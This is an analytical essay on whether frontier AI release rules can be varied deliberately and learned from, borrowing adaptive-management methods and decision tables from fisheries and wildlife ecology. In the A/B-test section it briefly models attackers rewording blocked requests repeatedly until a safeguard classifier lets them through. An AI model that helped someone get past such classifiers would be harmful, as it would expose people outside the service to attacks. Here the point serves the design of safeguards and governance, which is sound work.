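# Active adaptive management of frontier AI release: can rules be varied on purpose and learned from?

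## Harvest quotas and AI release rules: the background

Adaptive management is a method for running a system that its managers do not fully understand. They treat each policy as a test of how the system works and use the result to choose the next one. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and wildlife. In its active form, managers choose some policies partly for what they will teach, for instance by allowing heavier fishing in some lakes than in others. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face a comparable problem. Whenever they finish a model, they must decide who may use it, how soon and with what safeguards, with only a rough idea of what each choice will do. The proposal to vary such rules on purpose and learn from the results comes from fisheries management.

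### The manager's problem

A harvest quota is the total weight of fish that boats may land in a season. Once they have landed it, the manager closes the fishery. The right quota depends on the surplus, which is the weight that births and growth add to the stock in a year beyond what natural deaths remove. The stock stays the same size if boats take exactly the surplus and shrinks if they take more. The surplus itself depends on the size of the stock. It is low when the stock is small, because there are few parents, and also when the stock is crowded, because food runs short and few of the young survive. The surplus peaks at a size in between, and the manager would like to hold the stock there.

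A standard simple model puts the surplus at rB(1 − B/K), where B is the weight of the stock, K is the weight at which it stops growing, and r is its growth rate when fish are few. Suppose a stock weighs 500,000 tonnes, and boats have taken 100,000 tonnes a year for a decade without changing it. One biologist believes that K is 1 million tonnes and r is 0.4. If so, the surplus peaks at the stock's present size, and the current quota is already the largest catch it can sustain. Another believes that K is 2 million tonnes and r is about 0.27. If so, past fishing has badly depleted the stock, which could yield about 133,000 tonnes a year indefinitely if the manager first let it recover to 1 million tonnes.

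Both accounts fit the whole record because both predict a surplus of 100,000 tonnes at the present stock size. Ten more years of the same quota would produce data that also fit both. The manager can tell them apart only by observing the stock at a different size. At 700,000 tonnes, the first account predicts a surplus of 84,000 tonnes and the second about 121,000. To reach that size, the manager has to cut the quota for several years, and the fishing crews lose income from the cut whichever biologist is right.

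Real fisheries are harder than this. Managers estimate the stock from catches and surveys, with large errors, and a run of warm or cold years can hide the effect of a quota. Fishers also respond to the rules by changing where, when and how hard they fish.

### How the problem became a method

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters came to adaptive management through computer modelling. From the late 1960s they brought scientists, managers and policy staff together to build quick simulations of managed systems, including Pacific salmon, forest pests in Canada and ski resorts in the Austrian Alps. They repeatedly found that the processes that mattered most for prediction could be seen only over large areas or many years, and that few researchers had studied them. Holling set out the approach in a 1978 book, and Walters and Ray Hilborn wrote about adaptive management the same year. In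 *Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2013) date the term's arrival in natural resource management to those two works. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) then made the full case that managers learn what a population can bear mainly by managing it, and that they should therefore sometimes choose policies partly to learn how the population responds.

Walters was responding to two common approaches. Many resource scientists wanted to fund more basic ecology and keep harvests low in the meantime. Walters doubted that the separate findings would ever add up to a forecast for the whole system, and pointed out that managers who are always cautious learn little about how a stock would respond to anything else. Other managers acted as though there were no uncertainty and trusted that they would notice mistakes and missed opportunities without looking for them. In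 the example above they would not, because the results of a steady quota fit both accounts no matter how long it is kept. Walters wrote that there are some questions about a stock "that only hard experience can answer".

Walters also recorded a complaint by W. E. Ricker, a leading fisheries analyst, that the salmon biologists of 1978 used less information than their predecessors had twenty years before, despite much heavier spending on research. The biologists agreed, but replied that conditions had changed so much that the old data no longer applied. Walters did not wholly accept this reply, but it shows a limit of the method, because an experiment is worth running only if its lessons stay true long enough to be used.

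In the procedure Williams and Brown describe, managers and the people affected by the policy first agree on objectives, acceptable actions, models that predict what each action will do, and a monitoring plan. The managers then act, compare the measured result with the predictions, and use what they learn about which model to trust when they act again. From time to time they also revisit the objectives and the list of actions. The procedure suits systems that change over time and are only partly predictable, in which managers intervene repeatedly but are unsure what their interventions do. Williams and Brown think it reasonable to manage in some other way if nobody can monitor the results or if the results cannot change the next decision. They also concede that forty years of use have produced few successes.

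### What a release rule is

A release rule sets who may use an AI model, when, with which safeguards and under what monitoring. Like a quota, it can be tightened or loosened, and its effects depend on how a poorly understood system responds. That system includes the model, its users, the people who would misuse it and the people who defend against them.

The tightest rule is internal use only, which limits the model to the developer's own staff. The next tightest is trusted access, in which the developer releases the model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users, such as security firms or hospitals that want to find the flaws in their own software before an attacker does. For example, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted a new model at the US administration's request, and that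 hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The number of vetted users, the standard for vetting them and the safeguards the developer lifts for them can all vary.

With public access, anyone may sign up, and the developer relies on safeguards within the service. The main one is the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests or answers. Its makers train it on many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges to score how likely a new exchange is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer, the service blocks the exchange or reroutes the request to a less capable model. This rerouting is called a fallback. A user whose question about how a certain computer virus spreads triggers a fallback still gets an answer, but from a model less able to help in an attack.

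Raising a classifier's threshold stops fewer harmless requests but lets more dangerous ones through. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will stop 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it might stop 70 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests it stops will come from people with good reason to ask, such as engineers testing their own networks.

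The better threshold depends partly on what people do after a block. A would-be attacker may give up, reword the request or turn to another company's model, and an engineer may leave a flaw unfixed. The developer seldom knows how often each happens. Like the manager with the steady quota, it may learn little about the alternatives by keeping the threshold fixed.

Three further conditions can accompany any of these forms of access:

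- Usage limits cap the number of requests that an account may send, or the computing time that its tasks may consume. They matter most for harms that need volume, such as an attack on thousands of networks at once.
- Monitoring rules settle which records the developer keeps, for how long, who reviews them and what leads to the suspension of an account. Reviewers who see a whole history can sometimes spot an attacker who has split one dangerous task into many innocent-looking requests. Their records also supply much of the evidence on whether the other rules work.
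- Waiting periods put a delay between the completion of a model and its release, or between one group of users and the next. Testers can use the time to examine the model, and defenders can use it to repair weaknesses that the model is able to find.

The loosest rule is to publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifiers, limits and monitoring, and can train it further to remove its built-in refusals. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. It can tighten any of the other rules for future use, although it cannot undo what users have already done. A fishery manager can likewise lower the quota the following season, although overfishing can also do lasting damage.

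### Who sets the rules in December 2026

Developers make most of these choices themselves, under policies they write. OpenAI bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, which defines the most serious risks and describes how the company manages them. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

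In addition to these policies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

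The US government also reviews some models before release under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of classified tests of cyber capability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

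The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The detailed framework was still unpublished in early December, after the administration declined to produce key documents in a freedom-of-information case (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would exclude cheaper models with published weights.

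Congress has not put any of this into law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would give a Commerce Department regulator power over dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they think would formalize what the administration already does.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets public bodies verify the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. That aim is close to adaptive management, but California does not assign developers different release rules and compare the results.

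The EU AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply.

### The question and its five premises

Could the people who set these rules vary them on purpose, as some managers have varied harvests, and learn enough from the results to set better ones? A yes depends on five premises:

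1. The experiment is worth its cost. What the rule-setters learn has to improve later decisions by more than the experiment loses, counting both the harm that a looser rule lets through and the benefits that a tighter one withholds.
2. The system is predictable enough. Someone has to state in advance what rival accounts predict under each version of a rule, even though nobody can fully explain why a frontier model behaves as it does.
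3. Outcomes are attributable. Analysts have to be able to trace a difference in results to the rule, when new models, new methods of attack and users who switch services could each produce a similar difference.
4. The arrangement is acceptable to competitors. Rival developers have to take part, including any whose version of the rule sends customers elsewhere.
5. The experiment is lawful. Somebody needs the authority to apply different rules to different users or companies, and to expose people outside the experiment to whatever risk it carries.

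## What separates active from passive adaptive management

Developers and governments already change AI release rules often and watch what happens. Whether this counts as adaptive management, and of which kind, depends on how they choose the changes and what they compare the results with. Passive adaptive management is usually easier to arrange, but it can leave a manager with the wrong rule indefinitely.

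### Three ways of learning from a policy

Every major change in harvest policy is an experiment with an uncertain outcome, however confidently the agency defends it. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, start from this observation and distinguish three strategies:

- **Trial and error.** Managers make their early choices more or less haphazardly and later keep the ones that gave better results.
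- **Passive adaptive management.** Managers use the data they have to build a single best model of how the system responds. They choose the policy that would be best if the model were correct, and revise the model as results come in.
- **Active adaptive management.** Managers use the same data to frame several rival models. They then choose a policy by weighing its expected short-term results against the long-term value of knowing which model is right.

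In the earlier fishery example, two biologists disagree about how large the stock could grow. A manager using trial and error might set a quota of 80,000 tonnes for a few years, then 120,000, and keep whichever seemed to work better. A passive manager would choose the biologist's model that better fits the record and use it to set the quota. An active manager would make the temporary cut that could distinguish the two models if the likely gain in knowledge justified the lost catch.

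An active manager may decide not to experiment. Walters and Holling define active management by what the manager considers, so a manager who weighs the value of learning and leaves the quota alone because that value is too small is still managing actively. Their calculations for harvested populations suggest that in some years the best choice is to ignore the uncertainty.

Trial and error is the easiest of the three to mistake for something more rigorous. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, describes it as "try something, and if it doesn't work try something else". Adaptive managers, by contrast, predict what each option will do before they choose one. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, is more favorable to trial and error, which has served mass production well and looks unusually systematic beside the many public policies based on anecdote. But people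 who learn this way find out what worked and not why, so the lesson may fail when conditions change.

Managers may also learn something false. They tend to act after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whatever they do. Lee points to this effect, regression to the mean, as a source of mistaken beliefs about which policies work. A developer that tightens a safeguard after its worst month for misuse will probably see fewer incidents the next month, even if the change did nothing.

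### Two objections to passive management

Walters and Holling's first objection is that passive managers are likely to confuse the effects of a policy with those of the environment. If they apply one quota to the whole stock, a change in the quota and a change in the weather affect every fish at the same time. Even for some fisheries with more than fifty years of records, scientists still argue bitterly over how far fishing, rather than the environment, caused the declines and cycles.

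The other objection is that a passive manager may never discover a better policy. This happens when the right model and the wrong one predict the same results for as long as the manager acts on the wrong one. The two biologists' models make the same predictions under the steady quota of 100,000 tonnes. A manager who believes the stock is already at its most productive size will keep that quota, and each year's results will seem to confirm the belief.

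A manager who had started with the other model would have cut the quota to let the stock grow. The stock would then have reached a size at which the two models predict different outcomes, and the manager could have discovered a mistake. So what a passive manager learns can depend on which model looked better at the outset. According to Walters and Holling, the model that supports current practice usually prevails, because it seems proven and following it requires no sacrifice from the people who fish or hunt.

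AI developers can have the same problem. Suppose a company blocks all requests of a certain type because it believes that answering them would lead to attacks. It will then see few attacks that used its answers, whether or not the belief is true.

### The Everglades Rainfall Plan

Passive managers sometimes make very large changes. Walters and Holling's main example is the Everglades, a large marsh in southern Florida. Farming had destroyed much of it, and dikes and canals had altered the flow of water through the rest. Wading bird numbers had fallen drastically. In the 1970s, water managers began to guarantee Everglades National Park a quota of water, but the decline continued. By the early 1980s, most experts agreed that the birds were declining because they had lost habitat and because changes in the seasonal rise and fall of the water were making their nests fail.

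Congress authorised tests of new water deliveries in 1983, and in 1985 water managers adopted an "experimental" scheme called the Rainfall Plan. They released water to the park in a pattern as close as possible to the natural one, which substantially changed the timing and distribution of the flow compared with the previous two decades. Walters and Holling still class the plan as passive, because its supporters justified it by assuming that a single hypothesis was correct, that the animals needed a natural water pattern.

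They describe two alternative explanations that deserved consideration. First, white ibises may have shifted their nesting north to the Carolinas, in which case changes there could explain part of the decline. The second explanation concerns shallow marshes at the edge of the Everglades that flood for only a short part of the year. Birds once nested in coastal mangroves, fed in these marshes early in the season and moved to the centre as the land dried. Much of the edge had since been drained for farms and towns, and most of it lay outside the area the plan affected.

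If either alternative was right, the birds would not recover under the Rainfall Plan, and monitoring the experimental area would not show why, however careful the counts. If managers had listed the alternatives first, they might have monitored a much larger area, for instance by tracking ibis colonies in the Carolinas, and tried different changes, such as restoring water to part of the drained edge.

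### How much of an experiment is enough?

Specialists disagree about what makes adaptive management active. Lee equates active adaptive management with running policies as experiments, and says an experiment needs a clear hypothesis, a way to control for outside factors, and repetition to show whether a result is reliable. Lee admits that none of these is easy to achieve in conservation, and would accept conclusions that are only more likely than not to be true.

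*Passive and active adaptive management* (Williams, 2011) instead distinguishes the two approaches by how strongly the managers' objectives stress reducing uncertainty. Learning is a useful by-product of passive management, but it is one of the aims of active management, with or without a formal experimental design. The paper compares the costs and likely learning rates of the two approaches for a routine task, the drawdown of water impoundments on a wildlife refuge.

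A made-up version of that task shows how the definitions differ. Suppose a refuge has ten ponds, and the staff disagree about whether draining them in early or late spring produces more food for birds. A passive manager who thinks early is better drains all ten early. An active manager in Williams's sense might drain all ten late for one year, largely to see what happens. To meet Lee's standard, the manager would choose five ponds at random to drain late, drain the other five early, and repeat the comparison in later years.

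*Other Operational Issues*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of the Interior's technical guide to adaptive management, takes the broader view and counts both strict experiments and looser "quasi-experimental" management as active. It adds that managers learn fastest when they use randomisation, replication and controls, but that they must put off some of their other goals while they do so.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) also prefer Williams's definition in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. They see active and passive management as two ways for managers to choose between actions expected to improve a system and actions that would help them learn about it. Passive management is the logical choice when more information would hardly improve later decisions. It is also usually easier to carry out, and sometimes cheaper. Active management can be controversial because an intervention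 made to gain knowledge may harm part of the system.

A strict requirement for controls would also exclude some serious attempts to learn. Westgate and colleagues give the example of the Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, where managers vary the release of water into the Colorado River. With only one dam on one river, they cannot set up a control. Scientists instead build several models of the river and see which best explains the changes that follow a release. Westgate and colleagues warn that such a project risks becoming trial and error if it has neither models nor replicated treatments.

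The broader definition fits the Colorado better, but it depends on what managers intended. Outsiders have trouble checking that, because any agency that has changed a policy can say afterwards that it meant to learn from the change. Outsiders can instead check what the managers wrote down beforehand and what they then did.

### A test of four questions

The test below condenses these definitions into questions that a reader should be able to answer from the project's record. None of the works above sets out the test in this form.

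1. Did the managers state rival hypotheses beforehand?
2. Did they vary the rule in order to tell those hypotheses apart?
3. Did they have a comparison? The best kind is a group of similar lakes, users or companies under a different version of the rule. Where there is only one system, the managers can compare the result with what each rival model predicted.
4. Did they settle in advance how the result would change the rule?

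The last question follows from Walters and Holling's definition. Knowledge has value to a manager only if some possible result would change a decision. A manager who cannot name such a result has no way to weigh that value against the experiment's downsides.

A program is clearly active adaptive management if the answer to all four questions is yes. Managers who act on a stated model and revise it, but don't vary the rule to test it, are practicing passive adaptive management. Those with no stated model are using trial and error. The Rainfall Plan's supporters had a model and made a large change, but they named no rival hypotheses, so they could not have designed the change to distinguish between them.

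People often mistake several other practices for active management. The table gives the usual answers for each, though individual projects may do better or worse.

| Practice | Rival hypotheses beforehand | Variation to separate them | Comparison | Response settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Often |
| A/B test of a product | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Often |
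| Regulatory sandbox | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Natural experiment | Sometimes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| "Adaptive governance" of AI | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes |

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a product to a small group, and then to larger ones if nothing goes wrong, to catch faults before they reach everyone. The first users are often the keenest or the most trusted, so their experience may be a poor guide to what others will do.

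Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program shows that working in stages does not guarantee learning. The $300 million programme began in 1974. Its promoters presented it as experimental and planned ten years of pilot studies, followed by wider use of whatever worked best. Most of the early money went to large hatcheries, which did well until the survival of their fish at sea fell sharply. The programme's biologists blamed warm water. Walters and Holling report that wild salmon in the same ocean showed no consistent fall. The programme's defenders replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth.

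The only way to test that reply was to open more hatcheries in later years and see whether they also did well at first and then declined. Walters and Holling call a plan that deliberately staggers starting dates a staircase design. A developer could build one into a staged rollout by randomly choosing when each user starts.

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and keeps the one that performs better. Random assignment makes the result more trustworthy, but usually the only hypothesis is that one version will do better, so the test doesn't explain why it did. Williams discusses a similar approach in forestry, where managers might treat clear-cutting, thinning and selective cutting as three hypotheses about how to manage a forest. They could learn which one met their goals without learning anything about how the forest works. Williams warns that, without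 rival predictions to compare with the evidence, this approach can become little more than trial and error.

An A/B test of a release rule could still qualify as active management. Take the safeguard classifier described earlier, which stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests at a strict threshold and 70 per cent at a lenient one. Suppose 100 people each seek help with an attack. If they all give up after one block, 10 will succeed under the strict threshold and 30 under the lenient one. If they instead make up to 20 attempts each, rewording the request every time, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, about 88 will succeed under the strict threshold and almost all 100 under the lenient one.

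The strict threshold prevents two-thirds of successful attacks under one account of attackers' behaviour but only about an eighth under the other, and it blocks many more harmless requests under both. A developer would be practising active adaptive management if it wrote down both predictions, assigned the thresholds at random and decided beforehand which result would justify keeping the strict one.

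In a **regulatory sandbox**, a regulator lets a few companies try a product or practice under supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) suggests piloting new policies in sandboxes so that officials can adjust them before applying them widely. But the companies usually volunteer, and they may be more careful or better funded than the rest of the industry. If more companies applied than the regulator could admit, it could choose by lottery and compare the companies it admitted with those it turned away.

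In a natural experiment, a rule differs between places for reasons unrelated to learning, as when one state passes a law and its neighbour does not. Analysts can compare the places, and they can state rival hypotheses before they look at the data. But nobody chose the difference to test those hypotheses against each other, and the state that acted may have been unusual even before it passed the law.

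Williams and Brown describe "wait-and-see" managers, who hold back from intervening and rely on natural variation to learn what they need to know. These managers avoid the risks of an experiment but give up the chance to learn from managing the system.

"Adaptive governance" of AI usually means revising rules often. Reuel and Undheim, who borrow the idea from environmental governance, contrast slow, static rules made by a few people with fast, changing rules that involve governments, companies, academics, civil society and citizens. They propose standing committees inside government and scheduled rounds of revision. They worry mainly that AI develops faster than legislatures can act. They also favour trying measures out and revising them quickly if they backfire. This is close to trial and error unless officials say beforehand what they expect to happen and why.

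*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes something closer to passive adaptive management. Public institutions would act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and review their controls every three or six months. The paper also proposes "if-then" triggers, under which stricter access controls or an independent review would take effect automatically if certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appeared. These triggers settle in advance how new evidence changes the rule. But officials would not vary any rule to find out whether it works, and a trigger that tightened access for everyone at once would leave them with no comparison group.

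More frequent revision can even make learning harder. The Interior Department's guidance notes that managers cannot build up knowledge of a system that changes faster than they learn about it. It advises them to revisit their objectives, options and models less often than they repeat the cycle of acting, monitoring and assessing. A developer that changed its safeguards every month while also releasing new models would have little idea which changes had mattered.

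### A hard case: the duck-hunting rules

Every year the US Fish and Wildlife Service limits the length of the duck-hunting season and how many birds each hunter may take. States choose their own seasons within those limits. Biologists have several rival models of the duck population, which differ, for example, on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mainly takes ducks that would have died anyway.

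In the monitoring that Williams and Brown describe, crews fly 89,000 kilometres of survey lines each spring to cover more than 5 million square kilometres of breeding habitat. Biologists put numbered leg bands on over 350,000 birds a year. At least 30,000 hunters fill in a questionnaire, and about 8,000 send in wings or tails from birds they shot, which biologists use to identify species, age and sex.

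The biologists compare the models' predictions with the new counts and give more weight to the models that predicted well. A working group then calculates the best regulations for the coming season from the number of breeding ducks, the state of the habitat and the current weight on each model.

The programme states rival hypotheses, compares their predictions with results, and has a settled procedure for turning those results into new rules, but it does not vary the rules on purpose. The regulations change from year to year because the duck population, the habitat and the weights given to the models change. The Service does not lengthen or shorten the season to tell the models apart. The programme is passive by Williams's criterion, because what the biologists learn is a by-product of setting good rules for the season. However, it does not fit Walters and Holling's description of passive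 management, because it relies on several models instead of one.

Learning is slower without deliberate variation. In years when all the models predict much the same result from the chosen season, the counts do little to show which model is more accurate. But the Service doesn't have to ask any group of hunters to accept worse rules for the sake of an experiment. An AI developer could do the same without treating any two users differently. Before each change to a release rule, it would publish what competing hypotheses predict and how the result will affect the next change.

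## When a deliberate experiment is worth its cost

To judge whether an experiment with a release rule is worth running, a rule-setter needs to estimate what each policy would achieve under each rival hypothesis, how likely each hypothesis is, how much a trial would reveal, and how many later decisions the result could inform.

### Decision tables

A decision table has a row for each policy and a column for each hypothesis. Each cell holds the expected value of the policy if the hypothesis is true. Walters and Holling recommend the table to managers and scientists caught in a "battle of the models", in which one side defends the current harvest and the other wants a cut so that the stock can grow. In their simplest example, current practice has a value of 1.0:

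| Policy | Present stock is already best | A larger stock would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current harvest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Increase the stock as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

These are long-run values. The fishery gives up catch early on, which later catches more than make up for if a larger stock is better, but it gains nothing if the present stock is already best. To estimate such values for a real fishery, analysts have to simulate years of noisy data, the gradual shift in the odds and the eventual switch to the better policy. Several analyses of sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River suggested that a larger spawning stock could be worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry.

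Let p be the probability that the present stock is best. The experiment then has an expected value of 0.5p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 1.0 whenever p is below 2/3. A manager who puts p at 0.6 thinks the present stock is probably best, but should still experiment, because the expected value is 1.1.

That conclusion can reverse if the manager cares little about distant years, and so replaces the 2.0 with a much smaller number, or is very cautious and considers only the 0.5. Walters and Holling think such caution is hard to justify in an official who acts for many people with different interests, though they concede that decision theorists have no agreed rule for these public choices. They also think a table in which every option looks bad can be useful, because the frustration can push people to look for other hypotheses, reread the old data and invent safer experiments.

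### What a trial can teach

Their other example concerns a group of similar units, such as lakes, which managers can treat differently. The effects of the experimental policy last no more than a year, and the values are per lake per year:

| Policy | Conservative hypothesis | Optimistic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimental | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Here p is the probability of the conservative hypothesis, that the baseline is already best. The experimental policy is worth 1.2 − 0.7p, so it beats the baseline only if p is below 2/7 (about 0.29). At p = 0.5 it is worth 0.85, compared with 1 for the baseline, so a manager who had to treat every lake alike and expected to learn nothing would keep the baseline.

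Suppose instead that the manager has ten lakes and tries the new policy in one of them for a year. The expected loss is 0.15. If the manager then knew which hypothesis was true, there would be an even chance of switching to a policy that yields 0.2 more in every lake; otherwise nothing would change. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.10 per lake per year, or 1.0 a year across all ten. The expected gain from deciding after learning something, compared with deciding now, is called the value of information.

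One trial will rarely settle the matter, because a lake can have a good or bad year for other reasons. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a result should change p:

new p = pL / [pL + (1 − p)L′]

L is the likelihood of the observed result under the conservative hypothesis, and L′ is its likelihood under the optimistic one. Walters and Holling assume that results follow a bell curve around the predicted value with a variance of 0.25. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5, which is large compared with the 0.7 gap between the two predictions.

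Suppose the treated lake yields 1.2, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts. The ratio of L to L′ is then exp(−0.7² / 0.5), or about 0.375, and p falls from 0.50 to about 0.27. This is just below the 2/7 threshold, so the manager should switch all ten lakes. A yield of 0.85, midway between the two predictions, would leave p at 0.50. With any yield below about 1.18, the baseline would remain the better choice.

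Walters and Holling do not give the value of this single trial, but it can be calculated from their numbers. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the treated lake will yield more than 1.18 about 52 per cent of the time, and the manager will rightly switch. If the conservative hypothesis is true, the manager will switch by mistake about 9 per cent of the time because of a chance high yield. Allowing for both, the trial is worth about 0.30 a year across ten lakes, so it makes up for its loss of 0.15 within a year. For a manager with only one lake, the gain would be about 0.03 a year, and the trial would take five years to make up for the loss.

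### How many units to treat

A manager can learn more by treating more lakes, at a higher cost. The table below extends the calculation to larger one-year trials, starting from p = 0.5 and assuming that the lakes vary independently:

| Lakes treated for one year | Expected cost | Expected gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.96 |

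Each additional lake adds less than the one before, because the gain can never exceed 1.0. The best number of lakes depends on how long the answer stays useful. Of these four trials, the one with two lakes is best if the answer holds for one year, and the one with five is best if it holds for five years. A developer that replaces its model every few months may have little time to use the answer.

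Walters and Holling solve a harder problem, in which the manager chooses again every year. Working backwards from the future, they find the number of lakes to treat, for each value of p, that maximizes this year's yield plus the value of what the manager will know next year. If the manager expects to learn nothing, the best policy is to treat all ten lakes when p is below 2/7 and none when it is above. With learning, and lakes that vary independently, the best policy is to treat all ten when p is below about 0.45, and progressively fewer as p rises above that. Between 2/7 and about 0.45, the information is worth accepting a lower expected yield this year.

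The case for experimenting is weaker when the same shocks affect all the lakes. Ten lakes that share an unusually warm summer provide much less evidence than ten that do not, so the manager should treat fewer of them and stop experimenting at a lower value of p. Users of an AI service can also share shocks, such as a new method of attack that reaches all of them in the same week.

A scientist who wanted the most precise comparison would treat five lakes every year and leave the other five alone. The best number for the manager to treat depends on p, and Walters and Holling point out that nothing in their results resembles a test of statistical significance. They suspect that managers would usually do better with large experiments and crude monitoring than with the small, precise studies ecologists prefer.

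For a single system with no close equivalents, they find that an experiment is often not worth its risks. In years when experimenting is better than ignoring the uncertainty, the best experiment in their calculations is a fairly large change, because minor experiments lower the average yield and provide too little information to make up for it.

The lake example shows why. Suppose the manager moves only halfway to the experimental policy and the effects shrink in proportion, so that the hypotheses predict yields of 0.75 and 1.1. The expected loss in yield at p = 0.5 halves, from 0.15 to 0.075. But a yield of 1.1 would lower p only from 0.50 to 0.44. The strength of the evidence depends on the square of the gap between the predictions, so half the change provides about a quarter of the evidence. A developer that slightly raises a classifier's threshold for all its users at once is running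 this kind of experiment.

Having many units helps only if the agency can tolerate a bad result in one of them. Walters contrasts an agency that judges itself by the sum of its units' results with one that treats every unit as irreplaceable, and so acts as if it were judged by their product. If ten lakes each score 1.0 and one falls to 0.5, the sum falls by 5 per cent but the product falls by half. Agencies gradually adopt the second attitude when the public notices every local failure, especially when a community depends on the unit that failed. An AI developer could face the same pressure if a journalist traced one serious attack to an account in its experiment, even if users had done better on average.

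### When the possible loss is very large

A lake that does badly under the experimental policy still yields 0.5, but under a bad release rule, an attacker could do damage that far exceeds the rule's benefit to ordinary users. The AI numbers in this part are all invented and only illustrate how the size of the loss affects the decision.

Suppose a strict rule is worth 1.0 per account per year, and a looser rule is worth 1.2 if it is safe and −L if it lets users carry out serious attacks. Let p be the current probability that the looser rule is dangerous. Loosening the rule for everyone is better than keeping the strict rule only if 1.2(1 − p) − Lp exceeds 1, so p must be below 0.2 / (1.2 + L). This limit is about 0.09 for L = 1 and about 0.002 for L = 100. In the second case, the developer would need to be 99.8 per cent sure that the looser rule was safe.

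Few developers could be that sure without a trial, which seems to favour running one. Take a service with 1,000 accounts, L = 100 and p = 0.05. The developer loosens the rule for ten accounts for a year, and assume for now that this will settle the question. The value of the result then depends heavily on where the harm falls:

- If any harm stays within the ten accounts and ends with the trial, the expected cost is about 49. Knowing the answer is worth 190 a year across the service, so the trial repays its cost in about three months.
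- If the ten accounts can cause the same loss to all 1,000, the expected cost is about 5,050, and the trial takes nearly 27 years to repay.
- If that wider harm also continues every year after the trial ends, the expected loss of about 5,050 a year always exceeds the gain of 190, and the trial never repays its cost.

A small trial limits the loss only if the harm stays inside the treated unit and the developer can reverse it. Some trials of release rules meet both conditions. A developer could test whether engineers fix more flaws when the classifier blocks fewer of their harmless requests, and if the change turned out to be a mistake, most of the harm would fall on those engineers. But if a trial helps someone carry out an attack, the victims are usually people outside it, and one account may be enough to hurt a great many of them.

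Reversibility also varies, and publishing a model's weights is the least reversible case. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models decisions about publishing weights and treats irreversibility as a one-time penalty. On a scale where harm is weighted at 1.00, the penalty is 0.38 for a release with safeguards and 0.52 for one with minimal safeguards. A fixed penalty is easy to calculate with, but the right amount depends on what people later do with the weights, which nobody knows at the time of release.

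### Formal models of staged release

Economists have built several models in which society learns about the harms of AI while deciding how widely to release it. The model closest to a deliberate experiment is in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). A single developer has a finished AI system, and a regulator decides how many people may use it in each of two periods. The system benefits its users but may harm everyone, including non-users, and the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and the developer expects less of it than the public does.

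A limited release in the first period may reveal more. If M people take part, the chance of learning something useful is (M/K)<sup>a</sup>, where K is the number of people that would guarantee it and a is between 0 and 1. The regulator can then allow general release in the second period or order the developer to withdraw the system.

If the expected harm is small enough, the best policy is to release the system to everyone at once. Otherwise the regulator should begin with a test whose size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain per person from learning to the net expected harm of letting one more person use the system today. For example, with a population of 1 million, K = 10,000, a = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.01 (again invented numbers), the best test would have 2,500 users and an even chance of producing an answer. If the net expected harm per user doubled, the best test would shrink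 to 625 users.

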